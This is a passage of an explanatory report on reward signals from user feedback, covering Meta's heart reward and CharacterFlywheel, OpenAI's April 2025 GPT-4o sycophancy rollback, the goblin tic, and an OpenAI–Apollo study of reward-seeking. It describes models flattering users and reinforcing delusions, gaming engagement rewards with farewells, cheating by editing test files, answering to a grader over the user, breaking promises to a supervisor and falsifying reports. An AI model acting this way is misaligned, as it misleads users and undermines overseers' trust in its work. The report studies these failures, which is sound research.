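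Han and colleagues describe the loss in helpfulness as 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. Taken at face value, a gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would choose the original model's answer over the higher-weight model's about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 implies about 52%. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that training maintained helpfulness and safety, which is generous given the loss in helpfulness and a rise in safety violations of more than a percentage point in both heart-trained versions.

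This is likely because users seldom give a refusal a heart, even when the chatbot is right to refuse, so P[Love] sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. The team tried filtering such cases out of the training data, but this helped only marginally, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead. P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. The chatbot also began to say goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model trained with a weight of 0.3 overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!" and in some conversations repeated its farewell at every turn, most often when the prompt was unclear. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up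 questions as the original. If the rates in the table apply to the same traffic, the heavier weight added about 74 answers with "bye" for every extra heart.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. The researchers found visible gaming only at 0.3 and thought 0.1 struck a better balance, though the share of answers with "bye" had nearly tripled even at 0.1. They suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, so that a goodbye would earn credit only where the user expects one.

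### CharacterFlywheel's loop

Nine months later, another Meta team published *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of chatbots built mainly to increase engagement. The paper covers 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team defines its goal as "improving user engagement breadth and depth for social chat LLMs".

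*Breadth* is the average share of days on which people use the product. Someone who chats on three days out of seven counts as 43%. *Depth* is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used it at all. Both are needed because depth alone can mislead. If five people send 10 messages each and five send 2, depth is 6. If a new version drives the light users away, depth rises to 10, but breadth falls and so does the total number of messages, from 60 to 50.

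A model's parameters have no formula that links them to how often people come back, so training cannot follow the slope of engagement directly. The team worked around this with a repeated cycle:

1. Meta releases a version and records conversations, then filters them for privacy and safety and selects a varied sample. No character may supply more than 3% of it.
2. Paid annotators compare alternative replies by how engaging they are, mark unnecessary refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies.
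3. The team trains reward models on these comparisons, and smaller models that predict users' behaviour.
4. It uses the reward models to pick good replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and then to score new replies in reinforcement learning.
5. It compares the result with the current version in automated tests and in a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. A version that passes starts the next cycle.

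Annotators' comparisons were the main reward, even though the goal was user behaviour. Nie and colleagues explain that user signals stayed noisy after heavy filtering, whereas they could control the quality and mix of the annotators' data. That data was also noisy. In an experiment where three people judged each pair, trained reward models matched one randomly chosen judge only 59% to 62% of the time, rising to 71% to 73% for pairs on which all three judges agreed.

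The researchers experimented with signal models, which predicted whether a user would continue within ten minutes, send a heart or a thumbs up or down, or write feedback, and concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the useful clarifying question before it, which would teach a model to be wordy instead of asking. They also gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, a pattern the paper links to the flattery problem OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Approval rates differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a signal model could score well by recognising the use instead of judging the reply. The mood of earlier turns also affected the scores.

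The team kept only the predictions for continuing and for thumbs up, and used them to help choose examples for fine-tuning. Han and colleagues had found the same bias towards endings with hearts and tried to limit it with a smaller weight.

### The live tests and the overfitted version

The table shows the eight versions that followed the public launch in July 2024. The last two columns give the share of comparisons in which the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old one's.

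| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
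| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions. Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions improved engagement, which is true of breadth and depth separately. Six versions improved both, and four of those had confidence intervals that excluded zero on both measures. Some of the gain came from new features. Version 9 let users ask a character for pictures, which alone raised breadth by 1.7%, and from version 10 the model could send one without being asked.

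Version 12 had the highest win rate on user conversations and the worst result for depth. The team concluded that training had pushed the model into replies that the reward model could not judge reliably, the pattern Gao and colleagues had measured in experiments on over-optimisation. It set a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally near 60%, and says that later versions complied. But version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user conversations, and it had the largest gain in breadth. The gap between the last two columns distinguishes version 12 from the other versions better than the 65% limit does.

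Some unwanted habits had causes other than the rewards. The team removed every emoji from the text given to the reward model, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The team also selected training prompts on which the model's replies scored low, assuming these prompts were hard. Long conversations generally scored lower, so this method over-represented role-play and romance fourfold. The team then switched to prompts whose replies varied most in score.

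Safety classifiers check new characters, users' messages and the model's replies, and block those that fail. Human reviewers check doubtful characters, and each new model has to pass automated tests and *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Nie and colleagues don't report how well these safeguards work. Their table of results for all 15 versions includes the rate of unnecessary refusals but not the rate of unsafe replies. Their refusal figures also conflict, falling from 48.8% to 20.4% on user conversations in the table but from over 20% to under 5% in the text.

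### Whether user signals are more democratic

Han and colleagues defend user feedback by arguing that annotators follow guidelines researchers wrote, so a model trained on their judgements learns what a small group thinks users should want. Hearts, by contrast, come from "the people who matter most — the users themselves." The criticism of annotators is fair, because no guideline can anticipate what millions of people need from a chatbot, and it applies to InstructGPT too.

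But hearts are an odd way for users to choose how a chatbot behaves. About one message in a thousand receives a heart, and people who send many have more influence than people who send none. Hearts are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so someone who uses the chatbot for tax questions has little influence over its tone. The training data labels every answer without a heart as a zero, so a user who doesn't react counts against the answer. A heart is also a reaction to one reply in one conversation, so someone who sends one in response to a kind farewell isn't asking the chatbot to say goodbye to everyone else.

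Meta still made the decisions that a guideline writer would have made. Its researchers chose the heart over the thumbs-down, partly because hearts correlated with retention, and they chose to test weights of 0.1 and 0.3. Users had no say in how much helpfulness to trade for hearts. They also could not represent people outside the conversation, whom a correct refusal may protect.

The Twitter audit suggests a better version of the democratic argument. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted more of what they had seen, and for political tweets their answers went against the engagement ranking. A chatbot company could ask a random sample of its users the same question, weight each person equally and tell them what their answers would change. It would still need limits on harmful requests, and using the survey results could reinforce users' existing views, as happened with some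 tweets. CharacterFlywheel instead went back to paid annotators, but asked them which reply was more engaging.

### Users' welfare

Neither Meta paper reports whether people were better off. The researchers did not measure loneliness, sleep, mood, time with friends or dependence on the chatbot, and they did not ask users whether they regretted the time they spent. Nie and colleagues cite one study that found AI companions reduce loneliness and another that lists their harms, but they did not test for either effect among their own users.

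Their engagement measures cannot stand in for such a test. Breadth and depth both fall when a person stops chatting to meet a friend, and rise when a person cannot stop. An average also does not show whose use changed. A 19.4% rise in depth could mean that everybody sent about a fifth more messages. If all users had started at the same level, it could also mean that one in ten nearly tripled their use and the rest stayed the same. These outcomes are very different for users' welfare, and seven days is too short to see the long-term effects of either.

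The gap matters most for role-play, relationship support and companionship, the uses in which the heart reward worked best. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells the chatbot that the day is going badly. The original model and the heart-trained model both offer to listen. The original model ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The heart-trained model instead says that tough times are temporary and lists places to get help. P[Love] gave the heart-trained model's reply the higher score. Han and colleagues did not ask users or clinicians which reply would have helped more.

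## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on the thumbs up or thumbs down that users can give an answer. This signal was similar to Meta's heart reward, but Meta tested its reward on randomly assigned groups of users, while OpenAI released the update to everyone who used GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with users and praised them whether or not they were right.

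OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025), and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give an outside view in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They and their colleagues at the *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

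### From rollout to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to roll out the update |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout finishes, and chief executive Sam Altman announces that the update "improved both intelligence and personality" |
| Sunday 27 April | Late at night, OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation |
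| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins to restore an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |

Users complained almost at once. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI's second account describes more serious behaviour, in which the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI called the April version HH and replaced it with GG, a version from late March. By then Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

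### How the new signal changed the reward

OpenAI develops an update by testing many small changes to the training process separately and then combining them. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the freshness of the data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

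An invented example shows how this could happen. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary reward gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. A second model, trained on thumbs data, gives them 0.3 and 0.9. The total reward is

primary reward + w × thumbs reward,

where w is the weight on the thumbs signal. The flattering answer gains 0.6 × w on the candid one, so it overtakes once w is above 0.5. The engineers choose a safer weight of 0.4.

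Suppose they also improve the model's memory. The flattering answer can now mention the user's past successes, which makes it look better informed, so its primary reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The last column uses the exponential formula for reinforcement learning, with β = 0.1 and a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer.

| Changes made | Candid answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward | Share of flattering answers after training |
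|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5% |
| Memory only | 0.80 | 0.60 | 12% |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.92 | 0.86 | 35% |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.96 | 60% |

The candid answer still ranks first with either change alone, but the flattering answer ranks first with both. A team that checked only which answer scored higher would approve each change separately and get a flattering model when it combined them. Counting flattering answers would have shown the team the rise to 35% before it combined the changes.

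OpenAI has not published the real numbers, and its two accounts differ in emphasis. In the first, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback, which agrees with what Hill and Valentino-DeVries heard about the internal investigation. In the second, it calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each of the changes may have played a part. In neither does it report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so how much the signal contributed is unknown. If the signal was new in April, it can't explain why the March version was too agreeable.

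### Whether people reward flattery

OpenAI says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Other evidence supports this qualified claim. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to grade how far each answer in three public datasets of human preferences agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, where real users vote between two models' answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28% of pairs and less agreeable in 20%. The rest were ties. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, the figures were 16% and 14%.

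Arena's voters and Community Alignment's annotators differed more than the averages show when a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. The voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while the annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The two groups saw different examples and followed different instructions, so differences between the people may not explain the whole gap. Arena's voters probably resemble ChatGPT's users more than the annotators do, although a voter compares two answers and a ChatGPT user usually rates one.

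Even a modest preference can matter, because a low β magnifies it. OpenAI says it saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect. The Meta study also supports this suspicion about memory. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

### How the update passed the release gate

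Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions to a handful based on their scores on intelligence and safety evaluations, then gave those to some users in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from the version called HH and were more likely to come back to it each day.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
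| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, with some questions on suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B tests | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage | Positive |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

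None of the evaluations required for a launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the launch process. The company therefore had to decide whether to launch on the strength of positive metrics despite the testers' unease. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The two accounts of the testers' warning differ slightly. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees told them that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If this reporting is right, OpenAI overruled a more specific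 objection than the one it describes.

Preferring numbers to a hunch is sometimes reasonable. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that models often behave oddly and that testers can find it very hard to say what is wrong. A company that withheld every version that felt strange to somebody would also withhold good ones. But OpenAI could have tested this hunch. Its written principles, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had shown that people and preference models sometimes choose sycophantic answers over truthful ones. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

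### An error in the reward and an error in the gate

OpenAI made two separate mistakes. It trained the model on a combination of rewards that favoured agreement too much, and it released the model without measuring that agreement. A sycophancy test before launch would not have fixed the rewards, but it could have limited the damage to a discarded training run.

Fixing the reward alone would not have been enough either. When a company releases the version that brings the most people back each day, it can select a flattering one even if no reward in training uses their reactions. Return visits had become an important measure at OpenAI by then. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the *Times* that tracking usage had been controversial when he introduced it in early 2023. A company spokeswoman defended the practice by saying that people come back to a product they find useful. They may also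 come back to one that flatters them, so a high return rate could reflect either.

The gate was also a weak check on this reward because both relied on thumbs data. If users approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will do well in an A/B test that counts it. The positive result showed that training had worked as intended, but gave little independent evidence that the goal was a good one. Facebook had likewise used its interaction metric both as the goal for its system and as the measure of whether changes had worked.

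### What OpenAI promised to change

Most of OpenAI's promises concern how it decides whether to launch an update. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and treat deception, hallucination, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good, which would have stopped the April update. It also planned to improve its A/B tests and to let volunteers try some updates early. It promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

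The promises about training are vaguer. In its first account, OpenAI said it would refine its training techniques and give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction" when collecting feedback, but didn't say how it would measure this. If it checks whether people are still using ChatGPT weeks later, as in Meta's work on hearts, it would count users who have become dependent as satisfied.

Usage remained a goal. After some users complained that GPT-5, the default model from August 2025, felt colder than GPT-4o, Turley told staff in October that the new version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose aims included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI still faced the pressure that had favoured HH, though that does not mean it broke its promises.

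### Results for later models

According to Digital Trends, which relays an October 2026 report in the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. The company also says that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, against 86% for an earlier model. Even at 99% per response, about 40% of conversations with 50 responses would contain at least one failure if failures were independent.

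Independent tests also show progress, but with more exceptions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. Digital Trends reports that researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. However, 404 Media notes that the version of GPT-4o these researchers tested predated the highly sycophantic one, so their result doesn't measure recovery from the April update.

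Other researchers found that GPT-5 could still reinforce delusions. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes a test in which a psychiatrist and a psychologist posed as patients, and the chatbot often encouraged the delusions they feigned. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) graded 56 conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each 20 turns long, and found that results differed greatly between the chat interface that the public uses and the programming interface that researchers usually test. Through the programming interface, GPT-5's behaviour reversed completely between August and October, so a good result in one month may not hold later.

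The most recent of these tests covers GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model in September 2026. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to play a user who presses for agreement over five messages and another to judge the replies. Astra failed 27.4% of the 390 sycophancy scenarios, close to the lowest rate among eight current models. The highest was 64.4%. The researchers designed the scenarios to sustain pressure and favoured versions that another model had already failed, so these rates do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use. They did not test GPT-4o, so the study gives no before-and-after comparison.

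Pulipaka and colleagues also tested a quick fix like the one OpenAI made on the Sunday night. A system prompt that told Astra to put accuracy first cut its sycophancy failures to 3.1%. But in a separate set of 110 scenarios about responding to people's feelings, its failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, mostly because it ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared. A prompt written to address both problems reduced sycophancy failures to 8.2% without making the model colder, though the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules. A launch test that measured only sycophancy would have rated the first prompt higher.

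### The lawsuits and the question of cause

Many of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern GPT-4o, but few facts in them are specific to the April update. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* describes the suit that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, filed in August 2025. OpenAI called his death a tragedy but denied responsibility, saying that he had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use. Seven other parties sued that November. Kristie Carrier, a Canadian mother, sued in June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that her case and the related ones centre on the model's launch in May 2024.

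State governments have since made sycophancy part of their case against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite its models' sycophancy as evidence that it worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court had established these allegations.

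The reports of harm are serious, but they do not show that the chatbot caused it. The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died, but it had no comparison group of similar people who did not use the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so many people would have had a crisis while using it even if it had no effect on them. People in distress may also use it more. The same problem affects a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found the worst mental and social outcomes among the heaviest users.

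Experiments can test cause directly, but only for milder effects. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants that found effects after a single conversation. The results make it more plausible that a flattering chatbot harms some users over months, but they do not establish what happened to any person in the lawsuits. Even if harm to one of them were established, it could not be attributed to HH alone, because OpenAI withdrew HH within days and Alice Carrier's conversations, for example, ran for 18 months.

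### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI's accounts identify the thumbs signal but don't give its weight or describe the primary reward it weakened. They also leave out the A/B test results, including the size of HH's advantage, and don't say how many people took part or how long the tests ran. Without these details, outsiders can't judge whether the launch was a close decision or whether giving the thumbs signal less weight would have avoided the problem.

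The company has also not said who approved the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley oversaw it, but not that he made the final decision. In its own account, OpenAI says only that "we decided to launch the model".

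## Rewards that taught more than was intended

OpenAI never showed how much the thumbs signal contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. A year later it traced a much smaller fault, a habit of mentioning goblins, to a single reward. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published an experiment on a more serious side effect. They asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow its grader instead of its users or developers.

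### Tracing the goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The creatures mostly appeared in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) includes one user's example, which describes ovens as "filthy little goblins".

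The increase didn't alarm OpenAI at first. Goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that 66.7% of them came from "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose and that accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as any other response.

The personality's system prompt explained part of this, because it told the model to use playful language and to acknowledge that the world is "complex and strange". But mentions had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training as well. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had written during reinforcement learning with its answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the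 Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

That percentage is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how large the advantage was. OpenAI hasn't published that figure or the weight of the signal. The advantage could have been small, since a low β magnifies small differences in reward. It is also unclear why the reward favoured creatures. Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI doesn't mention any in its account.

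### How the habit reached other users

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. If a model learned about each prompt separately, as the exponential formula assumes, answers written without it would have stayed the same. The researchers tracked creature words during training, both with and without the prompt, and mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both.

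Suppose, using invented numbers, that the share of answers with a goblin triples both under the Nerdy prompt, from 2% to 6%, and without it, from 0.03% to 0.09%. If 25,000 out of a million answers use the prompt, the increase produces 1,000 more answers with a goblin among them and 585 more among the other 975,000. More than a third of the additional answers with a goblin therefore reach people who never chose the Nerdy personality.

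Developers can also spread a habit by reusing a model's output. A *rollout* is an answer that a model writes during reinforcement learning, and developers sometimes use rollouts as example answers for later training. OpenAI describes the result as a loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic, such as a goblin.
3. The tic becomes more common in the model's rollouts.
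4. Developers use some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The fine-tuned model produces the tic more readily.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match its examples, so the model learns their mannerisms along with the qualities they were chosen for, even if rewards no longer favour the mannerisms.

The loop can also weaken the KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from its starting point, because each new model can start with the habit the last one learned. Suppose goblins appear in 1% of answers at first, and one round of reinforcement learning multiplies their odds by 2.72, raising the share to 2.7%. If every new model started at 1%, none would go beyond 2.7%. But if developers fine-tune each new model on rollouts from the last one, the second starts at 2.7% and ends at 6.9%, and the third ends at 17%.

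OpenAI has weaker evidence for the loop than for the spread during reinforcement learning. It searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that mentioned goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate. OpenAI does not report how many examples it found, and it did not train a comparison model without them, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the reuse of rollouts contributed.

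### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause. Creature words were more common in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI never launched GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality.

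Retiring a personality removes a system prompt from the product but does not change what a model has already learned from its rewards and examples. When employees noticed the goblins while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI therefore added an instruction that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", with an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant to the request. The instruction suppresses the words only in Codex, without changing the model's parameters. OpenAI published a command for users who want to remove it.

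The public learned of the investigation only after outsiders found this instruction. Wired reported on the instruction on 28 April, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that OpenAI felt it had to respond because so many people were talking about it.

Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for pushing for lighter regulation while admitting that it is still learning how its models work. OpenAI says the investigation gave its researchers new tools for auditing a model's behaviour and fixing problems at their source. Those tools are useful, but people had to notice the goblins first, because no evaluation score or training metric had revealed them. The word "goblin" is also unusually easy to count. If a reward for one personality made every answer slightly more deferential, researchers would have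 no single word to search for.

### What reward-seeking means

The Nerdy reward strengthened a particular habit. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model the more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A "belief" here is information in the model that affects what it does.

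Reward-seeking differs from *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to get credit without doing the task properly. A model might reward hack without representing a grader, for example if it has learned a narrow habit of skipping difficult software tests. But a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as its grader rewards good behaviour.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader gives the same answers as one that follows its developers whenever the grader and the developers agree. Sometimes the model's written reasoning reveals the difference. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late version of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

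Reading a model's reasoning misses some cases of reward-seeking. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Putting the grader's preferences in the prompt is also unreliable, because a capable model may recognise a test and choose the answer it expects the testers to want. Højmark and colleagues therefore used training to teach the model those preferences.

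### How the two-copy method works

The researchers trained two copies of one model on synthetic documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded one style of computer code and another authority that preferred the opposite style. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents for each preference, so each copy trained on around 9,200. None of the documents showed an AI system adopting a style, because a copy might then have simply imitated it.

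The main experiments used three choices with no correct answer:

- single or double quotation marks
- a compact way of building a list in Python, called a list comprehension, or a longer loop
- code that catches errors and carries on, or code that stops at once

The opposing authority was the community of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The researchers expected the law to matter least and included it as a control.

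An opposing authority is necessary because a model that learns only that graders reward double quotes may infer that users like them too, which would be a good reason to adopt the style. The researchers saw something similar in early trials. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents in which European law preferred list comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support European law and started using comprehensions.

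Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account on OpenAI's website, define the *grader gap* as

The measure is how often a style appears when the grader prefers it and the other authority opposes it, minus how often the same style appears when the grader opposes it and the other authority prefers it.

The table applies this to three invented models, with users as the opposing authority. The rates are shares of programs written with double quotes.

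| Model | Copy one: grader prefers double, users single | Copy two: grader prefers single, users double | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the grader | 70% | 45% | +25 points |
| Leans towards users | 40% | 65% | −25 points |
| Uses double quotes regardless | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The subtraction removes any general preference for double quotes, as the last row shows. A gap of zero can also mean that the documents had no effect, so the researchers separately asked the trained copies what each authority preferred.

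A gap in percentage points is misleading when a style is very common or very rare, because the rate is already close to 100% or 0%. For averages across tests, the researchers therefore use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An increase from 46% to 54% adds 0.32 to the log-odds, while an increase from 90% to 98% adds 1.69, although both are 8 points. The second is larger because the odds rise from 9:1 to 49:1.

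### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four *checkpoints*, versions that OpenAI had saved during a reinforcement-learning run for o3. The purpose of the run was to improve the model's capabilities, and it included no safety training. Testing every style, every pair of authorities and both directions took 36 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint, and each copy wrote code in 14 tests.

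The grader gap, averaged over the tests, trended upward from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever authority opposed the grader. Gaps between the other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This is the best evidence against the simpler explanation that later checkpoints just absorbed the documents better, since one would then expect the other gaps to widen too. The researchers also considered whether later checkpoints reasoned for longer and so had more chances to recall the documents, but found that neither this nor several other explanations accounted for the rise.

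The results behind the average were mixed. The increase was clear in short Python exercises and in a test about broken promises, but smaller in the tests on ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises. In those last two tests, the change was uncertain or slightly negative for some pairs of authorities.

Quotation marks matter little, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a test of honesty. In this test, a model must finish a programming task that requires a restricted tool. To get the access rights it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then complete the task only by breaking its promise. The table shows how often the copies did so.

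| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any of the documents about completion, so those documents did not make it dishonest. The larger change came from documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. Copies trained on those documents kept their promises even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task completed. A second test, in which a model could falsify regulatory reports, also produced a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

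### Testing the measurement

Nobody knows in advance how strongly a real model follows its grader, so the researchers also tried the method on models whose training suggested what to expect. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In the short Python exercises, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. In the three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

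Højmark and colleagues attribute the result more to the training of that version than to the measurement, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. This is plausible, since training did move the gap towards users. But a change in the gap is more trustworthy than its absolute size, because one set of documents might be more convincing than another. That would bias a single gap, while a comparison between two checkpoints uses the same documents for both.

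An independent check came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. It had trained two models on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both learned to cheat by editing the test files. On list comprehensions in the short Python exercises, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more strongly than Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the result suggests these models had learned something broader than this one way of cheating.

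### How far the results carry

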